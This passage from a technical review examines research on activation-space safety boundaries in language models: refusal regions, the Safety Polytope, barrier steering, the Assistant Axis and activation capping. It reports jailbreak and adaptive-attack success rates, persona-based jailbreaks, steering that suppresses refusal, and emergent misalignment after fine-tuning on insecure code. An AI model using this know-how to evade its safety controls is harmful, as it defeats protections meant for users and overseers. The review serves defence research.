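Many of the jailbreak prompts that Gao and colleagues describe as successful probably were not. In a later test with six of the seven attack methods, undefended Vicuna refused 82% of the prompts from AdvPrompter, the method that supplied almost half of the jailbreak set. All six refusal rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of the set sizes used for the maps, so the test probably used the same prompts. If so, Vicuna refused many of the prompts that the maps show as jailbreaks, even though they lay outside the boundary.

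### The random-shift test

To locate the boundary, Gao and colleagues took harmful requests and shifted their activations at one layer by a distance $r$ in a random direction $u$:

$$a \leftarrow a + r\,u, \qquad \|u\| = 1.$$

With no shift, the model refused more than 99% of the requests. As $r$ grew, refusal declined slowly, then fell sharply over a narrow range. At layer 0, the range was about 10 to 20. They took the point of steepest decline as their estimate of the boundary:

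$$r^* = \arg\min_r \frac{d\,\mathrm{DSR}(r)}{dr},$$

where DSR, the defence success rate, is the share of requests refused. The slope is negative, so its minimum is where refusal falls fastest.

A flat boundary should be hard to cross with a random shift. The squared components of $u$ along $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, and because $u$ is random, each has the same average, $1/d$. A random shift of length $r$ therefore moves the activation by about $r/\sqrt{d}$ along any given direction. For $r = 20$ and $d = 4096$, this is $20/64 \approx 0.3$. To change the projection on the refusal direction by 5, a typical random shift would need a length of 320.

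A closed region does predict a sharp drop. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 15, and an activation starts 9 from its centre. A random shift of length $r$ is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre to the activation, so it moves the activation to a distance of about $\sqrt{9^2 + r^2}$ from the centre. The activation therefore leaves the ball at about $r = 12$ in nearly every direction.

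However, general damage to the model would produce the same pattern. If an activation of length 10 receives a random shift of length 20, the sum has a length of about 22.4. After the next layer normalises the sum, the original activation is 0.45 times as long as the total and the noise is 0.89 times as long. Random shifts of equal length do roughly equal damage, so a model that breaks at a certain level of noise would also stop refusing over a narrow range of shift lengths.

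The scores can't show which of these explanations is correct. Gao and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a successful attack, even if it was nonsense.

The paper includes four responses to one request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, each after a shift of a different size at layer 1. After a shift of 5, the model refused. After a shift of 30, it started to comply in fluent English, so at least some of the lost refusals are real compliance. After a shift of 80, it refused again, in a fragment that opened with a comma, and after 100 it began a slide presentation on the subject. The refusal at 80 is hard to reconcile with a single boundary between 5 and 30, though four responses are weak evidence of what is typical.

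A better test would score harm and coherence separately. It would also shift the activations of harmless requests by the same distances, to find out when ordinary answers become incoherent. If those answers stayed coherent well past the point where refusal failed, the case for a boundary would be much stronger.

The estimated distance also grew with depth, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a safety boundary that expands in later layers. But they measured absolute distance, and activations usually get longer as each layer adds to the residual stream. A shift of 20 may be large compared with an activation at layer 0 but small compared with one at layer 30. Gao and colleagues ran the test only on Vicuna-7B, which they describe as having no safety training beyond what it inherited, so it is unknown whether newer models show the same drop.

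### Pulling activations back inside

Gao and colleagues built a defence on this idea, called Activation Boundary Defense (ABD). It doesn't use the distances from the random-shift test, because they consider the boundary too hard to measure directly. Instead, at a few chosen layers, ABD compresses unusual values. It replaces a coordinate $x$, one of the numbers that make up the activation, with

$$x' = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta(x - \mu)\big) + \mu,$$

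where $\mu$ is the mean coordinate value at that layer. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so $x'$ always stays within $\alpha$ of the mean. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, a deviation of 0.1 hardly changes, while a deviation of 3 shrinks to 0.995. This confines the affected coordinates to a box. By contrast, activation capping, a method for stabilising the assistant persona, limits the projection on a single direction.

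An automated search picks the layers where ABD is applied and its settings. The search rewards refusal of harmful requests that carry an adversarial suffix, and penalises the number of layers used. It mostly chose early and middle layers, including 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and 2 and 12 in Llama 2. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation that jailbreaks act in those layers. But they started the search with ABD switched on at layers 2 and 12, which may explain part of the result.

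The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B with ABD | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with ABD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AutoDAN (evolved, readable prompts) | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
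| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

The paper's headline average of over 98% is accurate for Llama 2, but the average for Vicuna is about 76%. ABD did best against GCG, and the search had tuned it on a suffix from the same family of attacks. It did worst against AutoDAN, and on a larger set of 520 requests Vicuna refused only 21% of AutoDAN's prompts. The scoring here is strict, since an incoherent answer counts against the defence.

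ABD has little effect on ordinary tasks. With ABD, Vicuna's average quality score, assigned by a judge model, went from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5, and the time per query hardly changed. Gao and colleagues report no tests of over-refusal or of attacks designed against a model with ABD in place.

After ABD, every jailbreak activation fell inside the ball around the activations of harmful requests. The ABD paper presents this as evidence that the method returns jailbreaks to the region where the model detects harm. But compressing the largest coordinates would tend to pull activations towards the middle anyway, so the improvement in refusal is better evidence that ABD helps.

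### Safe text as an intersection of constraints

Chen and colleagues build their Safety Polytope from model replies labelled safe or unsafe. They record the activations for these replies and learn a set of linear constraints that the safe ones satisfy. A small network called a concept encoder first converts each activation $h$ into a longer list of non-negative features $f(h)$. An activation counts as safe only if $\varphi_k^\top f(h) \le \xi_k$ for all $K$ constraints, where the vector $\varphi_k$ weights the features and $\xi_k$ is the limit on the weighted sum.

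For example, suppose there are three features, which respond to violence, private information and cooking. The first constraint requires the violence feature to be at most 2. The second requires the violence and private information features to add up to at most 3.

| Features (violence, private information, cooking) | First sum (limit 2) | Second sum (limit 3) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
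| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | Safe |
| (2.5, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | Unsafe |
| (1, 2.5, 0) | 1 | 3.5 | Unsafe |
| (1, 1, 1000) | 1 | 2 | Safe |

The last row shows that the region is unbounded. Cooking appears in neither constraint, so it can grow forever without making the text unsafe.

A bounded region in $d$ dimensions needs at least $d + 1$ constraints for a similar reason. With fewer than $d$, some direction is perpendicular to every $\varphi_k$, and moving along it changes none of the sums. With exactly $d$ independent constraints, some direction $v$ satisfies $\varphi_k^\top v = -1$ for every $k$, and moving along it lowers all the sums.

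Chen and colleagues tried between 1 and 60 constraints, and protection stopped improving at about 20 to 30. Thirty constraints placed directly on Llama 2 7B's 4,096-dimensional activations would leave at least 4,066 dimensions free. However, the encoder expands the activations into 16,384 features that can't be negative, so a single constraint with a positive weight on every feature would be enough to bound the region in feature space. Nothing in the training requires such weights, and Chen and colleagues do not report whether the learned region is bounded. Their results are therefore not evidence that it is, even though the name "polytope" usually implies a bounded shape.

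The polytope also contains different activations from the region of Gao and colleagues. When a model refuses a request for help with a weapon, the activation at the end of the request belongs in the region of recognised harm. The activations while the model writes its refusal belong in the polytope, because a refusal is safe text. Activations from an answer about baking bread belong only in the polytope, and those from a harmful answer to a successful jailbreak belong in neither region.

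### Learning and enforcing the polytope

The training loss penalises safe examples for coming too close to any constraint, and unsafe examples for failing to break one:

$$L = \sum_{\text{safe } i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa + \varphi_k^\top f_i - \xi_k\big]_+ \;+ \sum_{\text{unsafe } i}\big[\kappa - \varphi_{z(i)}^\top f_i + \xi_{z(i)}\big]_+ \;+\; \text{penalties}.$$

The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ turn negative values into zero, $\kappa$ is a safety margin, and $z(i)$ is the constraint assigned to unsafe example $i$. The penalties favour small weights and few active features. The assignment step spreads unsafe examples across constraints so that no single constraint has to exclude them all.

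Some constraints specialised, although the only labels were "safe" and "unsafe". In a set of sentences about child abuse, one constraint responded mostly to words about kidnapping and another to words about bullying. Many others hardly ever activated.

While the model writes, the method checks the activation at layer 20 for each token. If the activation breaks a constraint, the method looks for the nearest activation that satisfies them all:

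$$\min_{h'} \|h' - h\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi_k^\top f(h') \le \xi_k \ \text{ for all } k.$$

In practice it takes 100 small optimisation steps towards an approximate solution.

Steering reduced average attack success across nine attack methods from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.1 points. One of the nine methods, Adaptive Attack, still succeeded 2% of the time on steered Llama 2, 14% on steered Ministral and 100% on steered Qwen2. Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether they generated its prompts against the steered models, so it may not have been an adaptive test despite its name.

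Some of the protection may come from incoherent responses. Chen and colleagues report that steering often produced these under attack, especially on Ministral. Scoring like theirs usually counts an incoherent response as harmless, whereas the tests of ABD would have counted it as a successful attack.

The unchanged MMLU scores also don't show how often the constraints flag harmless text as unsafe. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler defence that outputs "Sorry" as soon as an activation leaves the polytope. This cut Ministral's MMLU score from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the polytope must have flagged many harmless exam questions. Steering presumably changed the activations too little to alter the answers.

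### How many constraints, and what shape?

The refined polytope of Uehara and colleagues, which has a separate set of constraints for each of 14 categories of harm, also needed few constraints on a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. When a sparse autoencoder supplied the features, two constraints worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, and accuracy was between about 95% and 99% per category. The original polytope therefore probably needed dozens of constraints partly because its features were poorly organised.

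Uehara and colleagues also compared shapes, using 36 constraints to cover all the categories at once. Cones classified 95.6% of examples correctly, cylinders 95.0% and flat constraints 94.0%. They attribute the flat constraints' lower score to unequal scaling in the implementation. A quarter of the cones opened to 90 degrees and so became flat. The cylinders were meant to limit how far activations could lie from an axis, but 27 of the 36 shrank to a radius of zero, leaving only lower and upper limits on position along the axis.

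These small differences suggest that limiting how far examples can lie from an axis does little to help separate this text, so they don't support a region closed on all sides. They are too small to show which shape is correct. The training and test examples came from the same dataset, and no one tested the classifiers against attacks.

A small trial on 482 prompts suggests that high accuracy may not provide much protection. Adding the polytope to undefended Qwen2-1.5B raised the share of harmful requests it blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of harmless requests it answered from 96.5% to 89.3%.

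### Curved boundaries and adaptive attacks

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, replace the linear constraints with barrier functions, which control engineers use to keep machines such as robots out of dangerous states. A barrier $b_k(h)$ is a number that should be positive or zero when $h$ is safe and negative when it is unsafe. Their barriers are small neural networks, so the boundary can curve, and the main experiments use four for each model. They train the barriers on the model's own replies and label every token of an unsafe reply as unsafe, even a harmless opening word.

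To make steering fast, they merge the barriers into one:

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}.$$

This is a smooth approximation of the smallest barrier value and is always slightly below it. With $\kappa = 10$ and barrier values of 0.2 and 0.5, $B$ is about 0.195. If $B$ is nonnegative, every separate barrier is too.

The method, BarrierSteer, treats the activations of successive tokens as a moving point. Let $v = h_t - h_{t-1}$ be the move that the model makes by itself. When $B(h_t)$ is negative, BarrierSteer replaces $v$ with the closest move $u$ that satisfies

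$$\nabla B(h_t)^\top u + \alpha B(h_t) \ge 0,$$

where the gradient $\nabla B$ points in the direction in which safety increases fastest. The solution needs no search:

$$u = v + \frac{\big[-\nabla B^\top v - \alpha B\big]_+}{\|\nabla B\|^2}\,\nabla B, \qquad h_t' = h_{t-1} + u.$$

For a single coordinate $x$ with the barrier $B = 1 - x$, values up to 1 are safe. Suppose $x$ was 1.4 at the last token and the model moves it to 1.5. Then $B = -0.5$ and the gradient is −1, so the condition becomes $u \le -0.5\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new value is 1.35, which is slightly closer to the safe region but still outside it. With $\alpha = 1$, it is 0.9, which is safe. The setting $\alpha$ therefore controls the size of the correction.

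Tran and colleagues prove that if activations move as this local model assumes, those inside the learned region stay there and those outside move back towards it. They acknowledge that this proof about the learned barriers can't guarantee that the barriers have captured what makes text harmful.

The closed-form update takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for the polytope. They also tested both methods more strictly than Chen and colleagues had, training on 320 harmful behaviours, testing on 80 others, and including an adaptive attack. The table gives attack success rates.

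| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: polytope | Fixed: barriers | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: polytope | Adaptive: barriers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 63.3% | 24.8% |

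The polytope gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack. It also did much worse against fixed attacks on Ministral than Chen and colleagues had found. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to the new behaviours in their test. They were testing a rival method and may not have got the best out of it, but they did try several steering strengths for the polytope on Gemma, and attack success stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%.

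The barriers did better, and their side effects were usually small at the settings in the table. Over-refusal rose by at most 4 points, and MMLU scores fell by less than 2. The exception was Qwen2-1.5B, whose GSM8K score dropped from 24.9% to 13.0%. The polytope caused a similar drop. Tran and colleagues weakened the barriers tenfold and the score did not improve, so the size of the push doesn't seem to be the reason.

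The results depend heavily on those settings. Tran and colleagues state that they used $\alpha = 0.01$ throughout, but the results for every model except Qwen2 match their separate measurements at 0.1. On Ministral, the adaptive attack succeeded 61.3% of the time at 0.01, compared with 19.6% at 0.1. At 0.2 it succeeded only 11.3% of the time, but the model refused 68.3% of harmless prompts and its GSM8K score fell from 64.2% to 10.3%. The barriers therefore seem to protect Ministral without severely impairing it only within a narrow range, and anyone deploying the method would have to find that range for each model.

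Curving the barriers made a fairly small difference. Another experiment on Qwen2-1.5B used a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. Curved barriers reduced the rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%, and linear ones to 2.9%. A barrier trained on a single kind of harm reduced the overall rate to 4.7% on average, which suggests that the model's representations of different kinds of harm overlap considerably.

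Gemma is the clearest example of a model that remains vulnerable even when the boundary is enforced. At every strength from 0.01 to 1, the barriers stopped all of the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded between 53% and 73% of the time, and increasing the strength did not reliably lower that rate. This is probably because the learned region contains activations from which Gemma goes on to write harmful text, and the adaptive attack finds prompts that lead to them.

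## Where does the assistant persona sit among the characters a model can play?

The regions described so far separate harmful text from harmless text, or refusal from compliance. A chat model also plays a character, a helpful assistant that describes itself as an AI, and some of its good behaviour depends on staying in that character. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by and about many kinds of people, so it can play many other characters. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues mapped several hundred of them to find where the default assistant sits among them.

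### Persona vectors

Their method builds on *persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a difference in means, like the refusal direction, but for a character trait such as sycophancy. Lambert explains that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model uses this description to write pairs of system prompts, one telling the model under study to show the trait and the other telling it not to. Researchers then compare the studied model's responses to the two prompts.

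The projection of a response onto the vector measures how strongly the response expresses the trait, and steering with a negative multiple of the vector suppresses the trait. Researchers need steering experiments to check what the vector controls, as they do with the refusal direction.

### Mapping 275 characters

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another model, they listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and prepared five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 responses per role.

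A judge model labelled each response as full role-play, partial role-play (the model still identified as an AI), or no role-play. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. They kept any group with at least ten responses, so one role could produce two vectors. For the default assistant, they averaged activations from responses to the same questions, asked with a neutral system prompt or none.

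They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main differences between the characters. PCA subtracts the average vector $\bar{v}$ from each role vector $v_i$ and finds the unit direction along which the results spread out most:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\| = 1} \sum_i \big(w^\top (v_i - \bar{v})\big)^2.$$

The first component is the direction in which the characters are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to the first, and so on. Suppose four characters lie at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their squared distances from the centre add up to 20, and the horizontal direction accounts for 18 of that, so the first component explains 90% of the variance.

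| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of variance | One end of the first component | Other end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | Bohemian, trickster, bard | Engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | Ghost, hermit, wraith | Tutor, evaluator, consultant |

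These numbers are small for activations with thousands of dimensions, partly because averaging removes most of the variation between questions. Across 18,777 responses to ordinary chat prompts, the components of persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the responses.

The first component was very similar in all three models, and the roles' similarities to it correlated above 0.92 for each pair of models. The second component ran from collective characters, such as a hive, to individual ones, such as a teenager, in Qwen and Llama but not in Gemma. The third differed even more across models. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the first component again separated traits expected of an assistant (calm, methodical, conscientious) from traits such as flippant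 and bitter.

To locate the default assistant, they scaled each component so that the lowest role vector was at 0 and the highest at 1. On the first component, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end. On the next nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the middle.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* as the difference between the default assistant's average activation and the average of the fully role-played characters:

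$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} v_r,$$

where $R$ is the set of fully role-played vectors. The cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer.

The default assistant would score higher than the average character on this axis in any model because of how the axis is defined. The axis's agreement with the first component is more informative, because that component comes from PCA on the role vectors alone. But the cosine between them is 0.71, so about half of the axis's squared length lies outside the first component. The PCA also included responses in which the model played a role but still called itself an AI. The first component may therefore partly reflect the contrast between partial and full role-play, which the researchers built into the sample.

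### Does an extreme position make a region?

Whether the assistant's position is extreme depends on the characters in the sample. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same 240 questions with 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, but no characters such as bards or ghosts. In Qwen3-8B, the first component explained 52.6% of the variance and ran from individuals to large institutions. The default assistant was near the middle of this scale in Qwen3-8B and closer to the institutional end in Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between this scale and the Assistant Axis was only 0.23 in Qwen and 0.35 in Llama, so the main axis evidently depends on which characters are sampled.

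The result can also vary between models, even with the same roles. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release than the Llama 3.3 model in the main study, Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant was not at one end of the first component. They therefore recommend computing the Assistant Axis directly from the contrast between the default assistant and the other characters. The axis still exists as a direction in such a model, but it is not the main way characters differ.

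Even a stable extreme position on one axis wouldn't be enough to define a region. Suppose a persona space has two components, and the default assistant is at (10, 0). A character at (10, 8) matches it on the first component but is as far away as a character at (2, 0). A region containing only the assistant would also need limits on the other components, which the Assistant Axis doesn't provide. Lu and colleagues also don't identify a projection at which the model abruptly stops acting as the assistant.

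Another difficulty is that a model playing a role may still be in the assistant persona. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma 3 4B in three settings: answering as itself, playing one of four characters, and writing a story. After filtering out features that didn't distinguish the settings, they counted how many of the rest were active in more than one setting. At the three layers they examined, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-played characters, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories.

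Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of assistant features and adds others, while a character in a story lacks this core. They could also bring the assistant back mid-role by steering with certain early-layer features, which made the model interrupt the role and comment on how it would play it. The four roles were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, so it is unclear whether a character designed to be harmful would keep the same core.

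### Steering along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added multiples of it at every token in a middle layer. They assigned the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, the models usually took on these roles while still identifying as an AI.

Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to give up that identity. Before steering, Qwen, playing a debugger, gave its own name and said it was a language model. After steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to "the god of the code". Llama took on human and nonhuman identities equally often, while Gemma mostly took on nonhuman ones. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma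 shifted to a mystical, theatrical style.

Lu and colleagues then steered in the opposite direction during persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. They used 1,100 combinations of persona and question from 44 categories of harm. Without steering, these attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without a persona got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

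Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers significantly, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama was asked, while playing an eco-extremist, how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. It suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators when steered towards the assistant. Steering therefore seems to change which character answers, with much less effect on whether the model refuses.

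### How much of the axis comes from pretraining?

The axis also appears in a base model, which has had only pretraining, and this suggests that post-training did not create it. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on responses the post-trained version had written, and repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model, and the default assistant was again at one end of the first component.

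Both versions were reading the same text, which would make their activations more alike. The result shows that the base model already represents the differences between these characters when it reads their words, but not that it would adopt the assistant's character when writing.

A steering test gives some evidence about how the axis affects what a model writes. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. Because base models don't follow instructions, the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants, more people who called themselves friendly or helpful, and fewer religious callings.

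These completions described helpful humans. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. This fits the elicitation view of post-training, at least for the assistant's general manner. However, the geometric comparison covers only one model family, and steering the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with the first component instead of the contrast vector gave ambiguous results.

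### Activation capping

Constant steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that were already fine. Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping* to correct only the activations that fall too low on the Assistant Axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(v^\top h - \tau,\, 0\big),$$

where $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the floor. Suppose the floor is 4. If an activation has a projection of 1.5, then $1.5 - 4 = -2.5$, so the formula adds $2.5v$ and raises the projection to 4. If the projection is 6, then $6 - 4 = 2$, the minimum is 0, and the activation stays as it was. Constant steering by $2.5v$ would also have raised the first projection to 4, but it would have pushed the second to 8.5.

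Capping leaves all the other components alone and sets no upper limit. The set of activations it permits is therefore a half-space.

To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and the rest from other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th, which is roughly where the average default response lies, gave the best balance between safety and ability. The percentiles appear to count from the assistant's end, because they describe the 1st as stricter than the 25th. If so, about a quarter of individual responses lay further towards that end than the average default response, even though the default is at an extreme among the averages for roles.

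A floor at the default's average is also fairly strict. Unless the distribution is very lopsided, around half of default responses would fall below it, so capping probably changes many activations that were not a problem. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, calls the method a "light-touch intervention" in its summary of the study. That description fits the measured effect on abilities better than how often the method is likely to intervene.

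Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, at every token. These settings reduced harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues report no capping results for Gemma.

They tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, the last because they suspected that capping might weaken softer skills. Overall performance did not fall, and some scores rose slightly. This fits the findings of *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which compares steering methods as defences against malicious system prompts. Methods that took an activation's current projection into account preserved abilities better than uniform steering.

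If the attacks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time before capping, a 60% cut would still leave them succeeding between about 26% and 35% of the time. Even this may be optimistic, because Lu and colleagues seem to have chosen the layers and floor using the same jailbreaks and ability tests they report results on. The jailbreaks also came from a fixed set, so the experiment doesn't show how well capping would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

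In separate trials, capping also made responses safer in therapy-like conversations, where models tend to drift away from the assistant without any attack.

### Distance from the assistant is not the same as harm

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis predicts harm by combining the 275 roles with 10 harmless opening questions, then following each opening with harmful requests. The first response's projection onto the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers that followed. In a linear fit, the axis therefore explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

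Responses near the assistant's end of the axis very rarely led to harm. Further away, harm depended heavily on the character. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A low projection is therefore a reason to check what a model is doing, but it doesn't show whether the new character is dangerous. Capping applies to both kinds of character, so it would also interfere with harmless role-play.

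The axis is also largely separate from refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis at layer 20 of two smaller models. It was −0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the Llama model, moving an activation by 10 along the axis would therefore change its projection on the refusal direction by only about −1.2. This helps explain why steering towards the assistant produced so few extra refusals.

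Aspects of character that the Assistant Axis doesn't capture can still affect refusal. Zhong and Li computed a third direction, for a compliant persona, which was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis. Steering along it lowered Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the steered responses complied, and 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate.

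Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes refusal under a compliant persona, but that the persona blocks its expression in late layers. They got their strongest result, restoring refusal to 96.8%, by removing the compliance direction at layer 20, but this mostly undid their own intervention because they had added the direction at that same layer. Removing it at layer 18 did nothing, as expected, because they had not yet added it. The result at layer 22 is more useful, because removing the direction there still restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%.

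### Is persona space straight?

Lu and colleagues say that their assumption of a linear assistant direction is probably flawed. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue that persona space is curved. They collected activations for about 2,000 personas in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and estimated that the personas vary along 15 to 23 dimensions. Professional roles formed dense clusters, while fictional characters were more isolated.

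Researchers measured the distance between two personas along the shortest path through neighbouring personas, giving more weight to movement in unusual directions. In a curved space, this path can be much longer than a straight line. They then tested whether path distance or straight-line distance better predicted which of two personas would act more like a third. For Llama 3.1 8B, path distance was right 68.2% of the time and straight-line distance 62.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

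Some of that gain comes from rescaling the directions according to how much personas vary along them, since a straight-line measure with this rescaling reached 64.3%. The evidence for curvature is therefore modest, and a straight axis can still be a useful approximation. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) also supports this. In Llama 3 8B, linear and non-linear classifiers were about equally good at finding directions for steering most of the behaviours tested. The exception was a Chinese persona, for which the non-linear classifier did about 50% better.

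### Reasoning and mixture-of-experts models

The three models that Lu and colleagues studied are dense, so every parameter helps process every token. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Many also reason at length before they answer. Qwen 3 can do this, but Lu and colleagues switched it off. They name mixture-of-experts models and reasoning models as important cases for replication. The studies closest to such a replication do not measure the Assistant Axis itself.

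Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, examined 1,000 personas in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model. They measured how many dimensions the personas effectively use with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. In the earlier example with four characters, the variances are in the ratio 18 to 2, so the ratio is $400/328 \approx 1.2$. It would be 2 if the characters spread equally in both directions.

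Costa and Vicente fine-tuned a mixture-of-experts model on insecure code, which also made it behave badly on unrelated questions. Its personas then used fewer effective dimensions, especially in the final layers. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. This suggests that the model has a persona space that training can compress, but the experiment used one training run for each kind of code and did not locate the default assistant in that space.

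For reasoning models, the available evidence is behavioural. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations for persona drift in long coding sessions. Some reasoning models drifted strongly and others weakly, and the same was true of models without reasoning. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't seem to keep a model in its default persona, though behavioural scores can't show whether these models drift along the same internal axis.

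## Does emotional dialogue push a model out of its aligned behaviour?

In the role-play experiments, researchers told the models which character to play. Most users don't do this, so Lu and colleagues also measured whether the topic of a conversation alone can move a model along the Assistant Axis.

### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues compared coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind they wrote five user profiles, and a language model suggested 20 topics per profile, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns per kind. Another language model played the user. They used three models for this role (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), in case one of them played it in an unusual way. The models studied were again Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this time without a system prompt.

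In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they drifted much further from the assistant. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

To find out which messages were responsible, the researchers grouped 15,000 user messages by meaning and looked at where the next reply fell on the axis. Four kinds of message came before the replies furthest from the assistant:

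- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- demanding that it describe what its experience is like
- asking it to write in a particular author's voice
- disclosing emotional vulnerability.

Technical questions, how-to questions, and requests for edits or bounded tasks kept the model close to the assistant persona. Emotional disclosure is only one of several triggers for drift away from that persona, and the others don't have to involve a user in distress.

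The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the model's position seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said. The model may drift in a therapy-like conversation partly because the user's messages become more personal.

The projection may also reflect the wording of the reply. Comforting someone takes different language from explaining code, and a reply can be far from the default assistant and still be good. This experiment did not score the replies for quality, so the drift it found isn't evidence of harm.

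*ContextEcho* found that models can also drift during long coding sessions, mainly in behaviour related to identity and tone.

### Does the drift lead to harm?

The moderate correlation between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers came from role-play conversations, none of which involved a distressed user. For conversations with distressed users, the evidence of harm consists of a few case studies in which a person or another model played the user.

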